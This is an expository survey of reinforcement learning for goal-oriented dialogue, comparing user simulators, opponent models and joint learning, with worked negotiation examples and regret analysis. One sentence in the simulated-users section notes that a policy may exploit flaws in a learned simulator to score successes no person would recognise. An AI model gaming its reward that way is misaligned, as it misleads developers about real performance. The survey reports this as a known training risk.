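# Modelling the Counterpart's Policy in Goal-Oriented Dialogue Learning

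## How dialogue systems learn, and why the counterpart became part of the environment

A goal-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with someone to get a particular thing done, such as booking a hotel room, settling a price or persuading a person to give to charity. Because the conversation has a definite outcome, a developer can score it and use the score to train the program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The other speaker, or counterpart, may be a customer, a partner or a rival. Most research has treated the counterpart as part of the environment, which in reinforcement learning means everything outside the learner that determines what follows its action. A smaller body of work treats the counterpart as an agent with its own policy, a rule that gives the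 probability of each action in each situation, and tries to predict or learn that policy.

### One hotel booking

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design for dialogue systems with four components. One turns the user's words into a structured form, another tracks the state of the dialogue, the dialogue policy picks the next move, and a generator puts that move into words.

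*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) gives a sample goal for a user of a dialogue system, which is to book a four-star hotel in the centre of Cambridge with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday. Suppose the traveller opens by asking for four stars in the centre. The system reduces the sentence to the dialogue act inform(area=centre, stars=4), which consists of an intent and pairs of slots and values. It replies with another act, request(internet), which is worded as a question about wifi. After a few turns, the system's record of the conversation, called the state, holds every detail except the length of the stay. The system can now ask how many nights the traveller wants, or guess and book at once.

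Whether it is better to book at once or ask first depends on the rewards. In *Deep Dyna-Q*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a system to sell cinema tickets. They gave it 80 points for a success, subtracted 40 for a failure and subtracted 1 per turn to discourage long conversations. They also set a discount factor, γ, of 0.95, so a reward one turn later counts for 95% as much. With the same numbers in the hotel example, if a guess at the number of nights is right one time in five, booking at once is worth −1 + 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 40 = −17. If the traveller always answers and the booking then goes through, asking is worth −1 + 0.95 × (80 − 1), or about 74.

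Both figures are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected if the system performs act a in state s and then follows its policy. If the traveller is in a hurry and gives up half the time on hearing another question, asking is worth −1 − 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 79, or about 16.5. The hotel, the system and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from the traveller's policy.

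A real system does not start out with these probabilities. It keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every turn. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, give the standard rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the acts a′ available in that state, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The rule has no term for the traveller. If hurried travellers keep hanging up, the estimated value of asking falls and the system asks less often, without any representation of who is hanging up or why.

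### Where the counterpart disappears

The mathematical framework for this kind of learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of acts A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of each next state after an act, a reward function R, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and act, so the state must include whatever matters from earlier in the conversation.

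In a booking dialogue, the next state depends on the system's act and on what the counterpart replies. Write π_c(u | s, a) for the probability that the counterpart answers with act u. Leaving aside errors in speech recognition and the like, the transition probability is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_c(u | s, a), summed over the replies u that lead from s to s′.

The right-hand side is the counterpart's policy, of which the MDP retains only the left-hand side. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) made this substitution explicitly in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, where they defined their model of the user as "the MDP parameters that quantify the user's behavior". This treats the counterpart as a table of probabilities, as a program that schedules flights might treat the weather.

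Treating the counterpart as part of the environment loses nothing as long as the counterpart's response probabilities do not change over time. Such an environment is called stationary, and the usual guarantees for learning in an MDP depend on that property. Stochastic games, which extend the MDP to several agents with their own actions and rewards, keep the system's and counterpart's policies separate, but dialogue researchers have seldom used them. Kwan and colleagues found that most methods in their survey model only the system's side.

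### Why this became standard

The most pressing reason to simulate the user was that reinforcement learning is slow, and people talking to the system would have to put up with its early mistakes. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, estimated that a typical recorded corpus contains about 1,000 dialogues, while training a statistical system takes about 10,000. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, add that a learner has to interact, which recordings don't allow. If the system tries a question that no clerk in the corpus asked, the transcript contains no answer, but a simulated user can give one.

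Having a single learner also makes training easier. Once the counterpart is part of an MDP, many existing algorithms apply. When both speakers learn, each one's environment changes as the other learns, and their language may drift from human usage. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a negotiating program against a frozen copy of itself, because updating both had led the pair away from human language.

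Early dialogue systems handled slot-filling tasks such as flight booking and restaurant search, in which the user has a fixed set of requirements and the system collects them one by one. Georgila and colleagues, who later challenged the standard approach, grant that users in such simple tasks do not change their behaviour much over time. A developer can therefore average over many users and treat the average as the environment.

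### Simulated users

The program that replaced the traveller is a user simulator. The best-known design is the agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann and colleagues. It begins each dialogue with a random goal, made up of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). It turns the goal into a stack of pending dialogue acts, with a goodbye at the bottom, and produces each turn by taking one or more acts off the top. Each system response pushes new acts onto the stack.

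In their worked example, the system offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulated user puts two acts on its stack, first a statement that the price should be cheap and then, above it, a correction that it wants beer. It makes the correction first and states the price on the next turn, after the system has checked that it now has the right drink. When the system names a bar on Main Square, the name and address are filled in, and only the request for the phone number and the goodbye remain on the stack. This simple structure lets the simulated user keep track of what it still has to say and pursue its goal across turns.

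The number of acts taken off the agenda at once is drawn at random to represent the user's initiative, and the updates are probabilistic too. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) therefore objects to the common label "rule-based" and describes the agenda as a probabilistic framework that developers may fill in by hand or from data. Schatzmann and colleagues filled theirs in by hand and used it to train a policy on 60,000 simulated dialogues, with performance levelling off after about 25,000. They then had 40 people use the policy. Although it had been trained only with the simulator, it found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, helped by the fact that every task had a solution.

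*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) reports that a policy fitted too closely to one simulator often does badly with another simulator or with real users. Li and colleagues warn of a worse risk when the simulator is learned from data: the learner may find a flaw in the simulator and exploit it to register successes that no person would recognise. Their public simulator, built from 280 labelled conversations about cinema tickets, avoided much of that risk by using rules for the user's acts, but the simulated user's goal never changed during a conversation.

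With Deep Dyna-Q, Peng and colleagues tried to return to training with real people without paying for thousands of conversations. In each cycle, the system talked to a user and updated its policy from the result. It used the same conversation to train a "world model", a small neural network that takes in the state and the system's last act and predicts the user's reply, the reward and whether the dialogue ends. It then practised against the world model, with K rounds of this planning for each round of real experience. In trials with people, after 100 real dialogues, a system without planning completed none of its tasks, while one with K = 10 completed about 56%. Each figure comes from only two runs, but the gap is wide. Late in training, poor simulated dialogues began to harm learning, and the experimenters had to reduce K.

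The world model is in effect an estimate of the counterpart's policy, but the dialogue policy has no access to it. A practice dialogue gives the dialogue policy only a series of states, acts, rewards and next states, in the same format as real experience, and the policy does not use the predicted reply when choosing an act. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2020) object to this in *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness*, writing that both simulators and world models "remain a black box for the target agent".

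Large language models now serve as user simulators, but the simulator's role in training has not changed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats reinforcement learning with a language model as the user as a training paradigm in its own right, and *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes the same set-up for agents that use software tools. In October 2026 Phan, Huynh and colleagues, in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator on human conversations, froze it and used it as the environment in which an agent learned. They built it because of a gap they measured on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A fixed agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4 to 84.4% of simulated users when three leading general-purpose models played the user. Those models are too helpful and too explicit to imitate customers realistically. With simulators trained for the purpose, the agent's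 success rate came within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

The agenda has also come back. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model loses track of its goals when it has to monitor its progress and write its next line in a single step. They give the model an explicit stack, which it edits before a separate step produces the words. On retail tasks, with the largest model they tried, a composite score for sticking to goals and constraints rose from 73.1% to 91.3%. The same model assigned the scores, although the team also checked them against human experts.

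### Why negotiation strains the arrangement

A simulated seller is much harder to write than a simulated traveller. The traveller needs only a list of requirements and basic conversational behaviour, but the seller has to decide when to concede, when to bluff and when to walk away, which are the same decisions the system is supposed to learn. Georgila and colleagues argue that because both sides are negotiators, a good simulated user is as hard to build as a good system. A developer who could write the seller well would already know most of what the buyer needs. If the seller is written badly, the buyer learns the wrong strategy. For example, a seller that concedes too easily rewards absurd demands.

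The assumption that the counterpart is stationary also weakens. Georgila and colleagues imagine a negotiator so arrogant that the others change their whole strategy to punish her. Her own conduct has then made the odds she learned from earlier meetings out of date.

### Three test beds

Much of the experimental work uses three collections of human conversations. MultiWOZ is the cooperative one. Budzianowski and colleagues had crowd workers play a tourist and a clerk at an information centre, and collected 10,438 dialogues across seven domains, including hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. The traveller who wanted the hotel also wants a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area or, if there is none, a British one. These fallbacks are deliberate and make some users change their goal midway. A learner cannot converse with transcripts, so experimenters have to add a simulator.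 Zhang and colleagues used an agenda-based simulator with extensive hand-written rules, so the counterpart their system learned to predict was a program.

In Deal or No Deal, two people divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing; Ben values the book at 1, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing. Ann should take the hats and Ben the balls, so only the book is in dispute. Neither knows this at the start, because each sees only their own values. Both score zero if they report different agreements at the end or give up. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such dialogues. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes the task as integrative,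 meaning that both sides can gain from a good trade.

CraigslistBargain is classed as distributive, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues had pairs of workers haggle over real Craigslist advertisements, producing 6,682 dialogues. Both workers see the listing price, and the buyer also receives a private target price. In one dialogue, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens with propose(150), an offer of $150. The seller answers with counter(245) and offers free delivery. The buyer replies with counter(225), delivery still included, and they agree.

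For training, He and colleagues give each side a score of 1 if the price meets their target and 0 if it falls at the midpoint between the two targets, here $233.50. The sale at $225 therefore scores about 0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller. A failed negotiation scores −1, so even this seller did better by selling than by walking away. On price, one side's gain is the other's loss, but both have a reason to avoid a breakdown. A buyer who wants to push hard therefore needs some idea of how close the seller is to leaving.

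### Simulator, opponent model, joint learning

Three terms in this literature are easy to confuse. A user simulator supplies the counterpart's replies during training, and the system uses those replies only as experience to learn from. An opponent model is an explicit estimate of the counterpart's policy, aims or type that the system can use when choosing an act. Researchers use the term for cooperative counterparts too. Joint learning trains both speakers' policies at the same time, whether or not either speaker has a model of the other.

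One network can fill more than one of these roles. Lewis and colleagues trained a network to predict the words of both speakers in human negotiations. A frozen copy served as a user simulator by playing the partner during reinforcement learning. The system's own network served as an opponent model when the system used it to simulate how the talk would continue after each of ten candidate utterances. Georgila and colleagues trained two learners jointly, and neither had an opponent model, since each kept values only for its own acts. Deep Dyna-Q predicts the user's next act and uses the prediction for practice. Zhang and colleagues make a similar prediction but feed it to the policy before the policy chooses. Even then the policy may learn to ignore it, so the opponent model's accuracy and its effect on negotiation need to be tested separately.

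## What theory says is lost when the counterpart is folded into the environment

A system loses nothing by folding a stationary counterpart into the environment, provided that the system's state contains everything the counterpart's policy depends on. It is at a disadvantage when it cannot tell which of several policies the counterpart is following, or when that policy changes. We can see why by starting with a model of two decision-makers and then removing one.

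### From two decision-makers to one

In a stochastic game, each player has its own acts and rewards, and the transition probability T(s′ | s, a, u) depends on both players' acts, here a for the system and u for the counterpart. *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game* (Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues, 2015) proposes this model for conversations between people and machines. In one example, two speakers look for a time to meet, and each has its own reward for every slot. On its turn, a speaker proposes a slot, accepts the last one proposed, or asks for confirmation in case the speech recogniser misheard. Accepting slot k ends the conversation and gives the speakers rewards R₁(k) and R₂(k). Players in a stochastic game act at the same time, so whoever is not speaking takes an empty act, *listen*.

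Now let the counterpart follow a fixed policy π_c(u | s, a). Averaging T over the replies gives the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of an MDP, as in the booking dialogue. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), who set out this reduction for games in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average the rewards in the same way. Written for a counterpart that hears the system's act before replying, the average reward is

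R(s, a) = Σ π_c(u | s, a) R₁(s, a, u)

with the sum over all replies u, and R₁ the system's reward in the game. The result is an ordinary MDP, and it is exact. In any state, an act brings the same expected reward and the same chance of each next state as it did in the game. The total reward of a dialogue builds up from those two quantities turn by turn, so every policy the system might adopt has the same value in the MDP as in the game. The best policy in the MDP is therefore a best response, the policy that earns most against this particular counterpart. Q-learning, as the update rule for Q-values is called, can find it from experience alone.

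A fixed policy can still be responsive. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is stationary because its choice depends on past moves and not on the round number. A seller who drops the price by $10 whenever the buyer raises an offer is stationary in the same way. The MDP stays exact as long as the state records whether the buyer has just raised the offer. If the state leaves that out, it merges situations in which the seller behaves differently.

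### A buyer and two kinds of seller

A counterpart's policy depends partly on things the learner cannot see. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and can make one offer, either 4 or 6. The buyer gains 6 if the seller accepts the offer of 4, gains 4 if the seller accepts the offer of 6, and gains nothing if the seller refuses. A firm seller accepts 4 with probability 0.1 and 6 with probability 0.8. An easy seller accepts 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.9. With a firm seller, the buyer's expected gain is 0.6 from offering 4 and 3.2 from offering 6. With an easy seller, it is 4.8 from offering 4 and 3.6 from offering 6.

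| Offer | Firm seller | Easy seller | Even mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 3.4 |

A buyer who meets equal numbers of firm and easy sellers and cannot tell them apart faces an environment that accepts offers with fixed probabilities, 0.45 for an offer of 4 and 0.85 for an offer of 6. Q-learning will settle on 6, which has an expected value of 3.4, and no other single offer does better. A buyer who knew each seller's type would offer 6 to the firm ones and 4 to the easy ones, for an average of 4.0. The difference of 0.6 is the most an opponent model could add here. All of it comes from the easy sellers, since the firm ones should get an offer of 6 either way. A real model would add less because it has to infer the seller's type, and it may have no evidence of that before the opening offer.

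He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simple computer version of soccer. Their programmed opponent chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or only to defend. Against the attacker, a Q-network that treated the opponent as part of the environment averaged 0.811 points a game, while a network trained only on attackers averaged 0.897. Adding a component that processed the opponent's observed moves raised the Q-network's score to 0.875. Against the defender, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.498 for the Q-network, 0.504 for a network trained only on defenders and 0.493 for the network with the added component. Specialising was also risky, because the network trained only on defenders lost to the attacker, with an average of −0.272.

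### A counterpart that changes

Suppose instead that the buyer deals repeatedly with one easy seller and has learned to offer 4. The seller also learns from these meetings and starts to act like a firm seller. A buyer who still offers 4 now gains 0.6 per deal instead of 4.8. Of that 4.2 drop, 1.6 is unavoidable, because even the best offer to a firm seller gains only 3.2. The buyer loses the other 2.6 by still playing the best response to the seller's old policy.

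Q-learning's guarantee does not cover a seller who is also learning. It requires the learner to keep trying every act in every state, and to shrink the step size α slowly enough that the steps sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Shrinking steps average out the noise around a fixed target, but a learning seller makes the target move, and smaller steps make the buyer slower to follow it. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues add that a learner with no separate account of the opponent has trouble noticing when the opponent changes, because that change is mixed up with everything else that varies in the environment. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, call the classical framework inappropriate for learning among several agents for this reason. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues take a milder view, that single-agent methods are a natural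 heuristic when others are learning but have lost their guarantee and can fail.

Barlier and colleagues set a second condition for using an MDP: the user must cooperate with the system. The averages above do not depend on cooperation, so an MDP can model a hostile seller with a fixed policy as well as it can a helpful traveller. But a counterpart with its own aims has a reason to change its policy when the system's policy changes, so in practice the two conditions tend to fail together.

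Training each speaker separately does not solve the problem either, as Barlier and colleagues point out. For example, a buyer trained on easy sellers offers 4, and a seller trained on generous buyers holds out for 6. Each is optimal for the partner it trained with, but together they rarely make a deal. Barlier and colleagues therefore train both speakers jointly and aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Every discounted stochastic game has at least one equilibrium and may have many, and in some games every equilibrium requires the players to randomise. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum return against anyone. In other games it is optimal only if the counterpart plays its part of the same equilibrium, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite several experiments in which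 people usually did not.

A system can also keep adjusting to its current counterpart. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the methods into five groups by how they deal with change, and the buyer would recover much faster with some groups than with others. To compare them, suppose the seller reveals its lowest acceptable price after each deal, so the buyer can keep complete counts.

Methods classed as "ignore" assume that the counterpart is stationary. One example is fictitious play, in which a player counts the other's past actions, treats the frequencies as the other's policy and plays a best response to them. After 100 deals with an easy seller, the buyer's counts show about 80 in which the seller would have taken 4 and 90 in which it would have taken 6. If the seller then turns firm, the old counts lead the buyer to keep offering 4 for another 47 deals, earning 2.6 less per deal than it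 would by offering 6, or about 122 less in all.

Methods that "forget" give more weight to recent experience. A buyer who counts only the last 20 deals would switch after about seven firm ones. But estimates from 20 deals are noisy, so a run of bad luck can look like a change of policy.

Other methods target a known set of opponents. A buyer who has profiles of the firm and easy sellers only has to decide which one fits. A firm seller refuses an offer of 4 with probability 0.9 and an easy one with probability 0.2, so from even odds, two refusals make it about 20 to 1 that the seller is firm. Choosing between profiles is much faster, but a seller who fits neither will mislead the buyer.

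Methods that learn opponent models build such profiles from scratch, check whether the current one still predicts the seller's behaviour well, and may keep old ones in case the seller returns to an earlier policy. They generally assume that the seller rarely changes policy and does not reason about the buyer. The last group, "theory of mind" methods, drops the second assumption and models the counterpart's model of the system. Such a buyer might work out that the seller is holding out because earlier buyers gave in. The reasoning has to start from an assumed set of simple strategies, and it can require a lot of computation.

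### How much adaptation can guarantee

No single policy is best against every counterpart, which is why modelling the counterpart can help. The two ordinary sellers in the example are enough to show this, because the buyer must make an opening offer before seeing any evidence of whether the seller is firm or easy, and no offer suits both. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for two negotiation games, one over a price and one over an exchange of resources. It also proves that if the system has M possible messages, then for any fixed policy there is a counterpart against which that policy earns at most 1/M of what a best response would earn. The proof constructs a counterpart that makes a deal only if the system opens with the message its policy is least likely to send, which has a probability of at most 1/M.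 This counterpart is unlike a real negotiator, so the bound is a poor guide to losses against people.

Since no fixed policy is adequate, Liu and colleagues use smooth fictitious play, which has a guarantee about adaptation. It works like fictitious play, except that the player adds random noise to the estimated value of each action before choosing the highest. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. Without noise, an opponent who understood the method could predict and exploit every move.

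The guarantee concerns regret, which measures how much more the player would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. Write π_t for the player's policy in round t, c_t for the counterpart's policy in that round, and V for the expected reward. The regret over T rounds is

max over π of Σ [V(π, c_t) − V(π_t, c_t)]

Liu and colleagues show that the expected regret of smooth fictitious play is at most of order √T, whatever policies the counterpart uses, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T. They state the result for normal-form games, in which each player picks one action from a finite list. In conversation, people seldom repeat a sentence exactly, so counting past actions, as smooth fictitious play does, is useless. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the counts with a language model that imitates the counterpart, and the theorem does not cover this method,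 though it motivates it.

A method that treats the counterpart as stationary has a guarantee even against counterparts that change, because regret compares the learner only with the best single offer repeated in every deal. The buyer who used ordinary fictitious play needed 47 deals to notice that the seller had turned firm, and expects to gain 508.2 over all 147 deals. Offering 6 every time would have brought 510.4, so the regret is only 2.2. A buyer who had switched as soon as the seller changed would have gained 630.4, so a learner can have low regret and still lose a lot by adapting slowly.

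Regret of this kind also ignores how the counterpart would have reacted to different play. The formula keeps each c_t as it was, even when it asks what a different policy would have earned. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, call it external regret and argue that it is inadequate against counterparts that adapt. They use policy regret instead, which compares the player's earnings with

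max over π of Σ V(π, c_t^π)

where c_t^π is the policy the counterpart would have had in round t if the player had used π from the start.

External regret and policy regret can differ completely. Suppose a seller behaves like the easy type until someone offers 6, and like the firm type ever after. A buyer who offers 6 in each of 100 deals gains 3.6 from the first and 3.2 from each of the others, or 320.4 in total. External regret compares this total with the 64.2 the buyer would gain by always offering 4 if the seller still turned firm from the second deal on, so the buyer has no external regret. But a buyer who had offered 4 every time would have kept the seller easy and gained 480. The policy regret is therefore 159.6, and it grows by 1.6 with every further deal. Watching the seller more closely afterwards would not help, because the first offer had already made the seller firm. To avoid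 this loss, the buyer would have needed some idea of how the seller would react before making that offer.

The guarantees for policy regret are correspondingly weaker. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that for any learner there is a counterpart with unlimited memory against which policy regret grows in proportion to T. They obtain regret of order √T only when the counterpart remembers a limited number of the learner's past policies, reacts to them by a fixed rule, and reacts similarly to similar policies. Without the last condition, regret can grow in proportion to T until the number of dialogues reaches the number of policies the learner could use. With two acts, ten states and five turns, that number is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. If the counterpart has a fixed rule and no memory of past policies, the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

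### What errors in the model cost

An opponent model is an estimate, and the system may act on its mistakes. Liu and colleagues measure the model's error at each of the counterpart's turns as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real counterpart assign to any set of replies. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the estimated value of any given policy is off by at most the sum of these errors over the counterpart's remaining turns. For example, if the model is off by at most 0.02 at each of five turns, the value is off by at most 0.10. The errors add up rather than compound because each turn adds at most a 0.02 chance that the simulated conversation diverges from the real one, and a divergence changes the reward by at most 1.

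A policy chosen as the best against the model falls short of the true best response by at most twice the same sum of errors. Liu and colleagues, in a second claim of the same theorem, incorrectly give the limit as the sum itself. Suppose the system can word an offer in two ways, and a deal is worth 1 either way. The counterpart would accept the first wording with probability 0.50 and the second with probability 0.59. A model with an error of 0.05 can put these at 0.55 and 0.54. The system then picks the first wording and loses 0.09, which is more than 0.05 because the model overestimates one option and underestimates the other, and both errors contribute to the loss.

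The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which uses the fact that the highest value the model predicts must be close to the highest true value. In the example these are 0.55 and 0.59, which are within 0.05 of each other. But the system receives the true value of the wording it chose, which is 0.50, rather than the predicted 0.55. The main conclusion still holds, since the loss still grows linearly with the model's errors.

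Both limits describe the worst case, and an error has no effect unless it changes the system's choice. Suppose the buyer's model estimates a firm seller's chance of accepting 4 as 0.5, when it is really 0.1. Offering 4 then appears to be worth 3.0, which is less than the 3.2 from offering 6. The buyer still offers 6 and loses nothing, so a much more accurate model would do no better. But if the estimate is slightly worse, at 0.55, offering 4 appears to be worth 3.3, and the buyer offers 4 and loses 2.6.

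### Whether adapting requires a model

There is a strong argument that the system does not need an opponent model for any of this. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formalises it, an opponent model derives its estimate from data such as the interaction history, and the system bases its act on that estimate. The act therefore still depends on the history, so a policy that reads the history directly could produce any behaviour that a system with an opponent model can.

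Suppose the buyer from the earlier example meets one seller for ten separate deals, and the seller is equally likely to be firm or easy and does not change. Offering 6 every time is worth 34. The buyer can do better by offering 4 in the first deal, then continuing to offer 4 if the seller accepted and otherwise offering 6 from then on. The first deal is then worth only 2.7, but each later one is worth 3.75, for a total of about 36.5. Knowing the seller's type from the start would be worth 40. The rule doesn't use the seller's type, but a buyer with an explicit model would make the same offer in the second deal, after calculating that an acceptance raises the chance that the seller is easy from 1/2 to 8/9 and that a refusal lowers it to 2/11.

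Ordinary reinforcement learning can find policies like this. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. One kind of agent used a standard algorithm that treats the other player as part of the environment. Its recurrent network took in the history of play, but it had no explicit opponent model and no information about whom it was playing. After training against a wide range of fixed strategies, it adapted to each within a single game and played a best response.

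Weis and colleagues also trained agents against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners. The agents came to cooperate with each other, but when the experimenters told them at the start of each game who their opponent was, they fell into mutual defection. Knowing the opponent removed the need to adapt during the game, and with it the pressure to cooperate. So explicit knowledge of a counterpart can leave both sides worse off.

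Adapting is also risky, because the counterpart can learn to exploit it. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a newcomer against it, the newcomer learned to exploit the agent's adjustments and scored about 1.25 a round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Agents that planned with a learned predictive model were open to the same kind of exploitation, so having an explicit model does not prevent it.

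These results come from a game with two moves, and a system with access to the history may not use it well. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, negotiate over a price for 20 rounds with access to the record of earlier rounds. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five rounds as in the first five. Nobody had trained these models to adapt to an opponent, whereas the agents in the prisoner's dilemma had practised against many. The ability to adapt seems to come more from training against varied counterparts than from access to the record.

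An explicit model may make learning faster. To play the ten deals well, a buyer with a model of the two types has to estimate four acceptance probabilities and the share of each type. A buyer who learned a separate value for every possible history would face 4⁹, or 262,144, histories by the tenth deal, since each deal has two possible offers and two possible answers. A neural network doesn't need to see every history because it can treat similar ones alike, but it still has to learn from rewards alone which features of the history matter. An explicit model can learn from every reply the counterpart gives, including those in conversations that end in failure.

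Even this advantage is uncertain. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *L2E* that accurate opponent models themselves require a lot of data and work poorly on unfamiliar opponents. They instead train a policy without an explicit opponent model that can adapt to a new opponent with a few parameter updates after a few games. In the soccer experiments of He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, training the network to also predict the opponent's action raised one design's average reward from 0.660 to 0.672 and lowered another's from 0.675 to 0.664. The second design already had separate sub-networks that could specialise in different opponents, so it may have needed the extra signal less.

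The objection holds only if the policy has enough capacity and training to make full use of the history. An opponent model can add information from outside the current history, such as recordings of other people's negotiations. A system can also use the model to simulate possible replies before speaking, which adds computation to each turn. A large enough policy with enough training could in principle gain these benefits without one. If so, an opponent model should help most when training dialogues are scarce, and a fair test should compare it with a policy that sees the same history and trains on the same amount of conversation.

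## Experiments in which both speakers learn at the same time

In joint learning, each speaker acts as the other's training partner, so the developer does not have to write a simulated user. But each speaker's environment changes as the other learns, so the usual guarantees no longer hold. The experiments test how much this matters in practice and which algorithms work despite it. Few of the learners contain an opponent model, so a good result for joint learning is not in itself evidence that modelling the counterpart helps.

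### Furnishing a room

English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*, trained two speakers who had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each piece had a point value, and each speaker had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if the room had a red couch. Both speakers received the same score, which was the value of the furniture minus a penalty for each violated preference and a small penalty for every move. A speaker could propose an item, accept or reject one, reveal a preference or hand over the turn. Each speaker's state consisted of only five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a proposal was pending.

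Both speakers used a single-agent method. After each dialogue, each speaker averaged the final score into its estimate for every act it had performed, in the state where it had performed it. Early in training, each speaker learns to respond to a partner that has learned almost nothing, and the partner's odd habits can become permanent. English and Heeman therefore made the speakers choose 80% of their acts at random at first, and lowered the rate in stages. Each speaker first learned to deal with a nearly random partner and gradually came to rely on its partner's learned behaviour.

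With a penalty of a tenth of a point per move, 63% of the trained pairs reached the top score of about 44.8. English and Heeman describe this as a lack of convergence, but even the worst pairs scored about 43.8, whereas a hand-written pair in which one speaker accepted everything scored 32.5. Training ten pairs and keeping the best gave an average of 44.9, close to the 45.0 of the best hand-written pair. The learned system also found furniture of similar value with hand-written partners it had not trained with, although the conversations took longer.

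English and Heeman wrote the reward function themselves. In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2012) wanted a system and a simulated user that adapt to each other as people do, which requires the simulated user to have realistic aims. According to Georgila and colleagues, Chandramohan's team used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They inferred one reward function for the system and another for the user from a corpus of conversations, and then let both speakers improve their policies with single-agent methods.

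### Sharing apples and oranges

Georgila and colleagues asked whether algorithms designed for several learners would do better. Their two agents divide equal numbers of apples and oranges. Agent 1 earns 300 points for each apple and 200 for each orange, and Agent 2 earns the reverse. Neither knows the other's values. An agent can offer any combination of fruit or accept the current offer, and loses 10 points for each act. The negotiation ends without a deal after 20 offers from each side. With four fruits of each kind, the best joint outcome gives Agent 1 all the apples and Agent 2 all the oranges. Each then earns 1,200 points, minus the 10 for making or accepting the offer.

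An agent's state records the current offer, how often the other side has rejected it, and whether anyone has accepted it. With four fruits of each kind, there are 250 states and 26 acts, so each agent has to learn 6,500 Q-values. With seven of each, the number rises to 41,600.

The study compares Q-learning with policy hill-climbing. Both use the same rule to update Q-values. Outside of exploration, a Q-learner always performs the act with the highest value, so a tiny change in two estimates can make it switch abruptly from one offer to another. A hill-climber also stores a probability for each act and changes these probabilities gradually. At each step it does the following:

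1. It updates the Q-value of the act it has just performed.
2. It finds the act with the highest Q-value in that state.
3. It takes up to δ/(n − 1) of probability from each of the other acts, where n is the number of acts and δ is a step size.
4. It gives everything it has taken to the best act.

With 26 equally likely acts and δ = 0.05, an update raises the probability of the best act by 0.05 and lowers that of each other act by 0.002. If the same act stays best, its probability reaches 1 after 20 updates, or after five with δ = 0.2.

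The "win or learn fast" (WoLF) variant switches between these two step sizes. The agent keeps a running average of its past policies and uses its Q-values to compare that average with its current policy. If the current policy has the higher expected value, the agent counts as winning and uses the small step, which gives the other side time to adapt. Otherwise it counts as losing and uses the large step.

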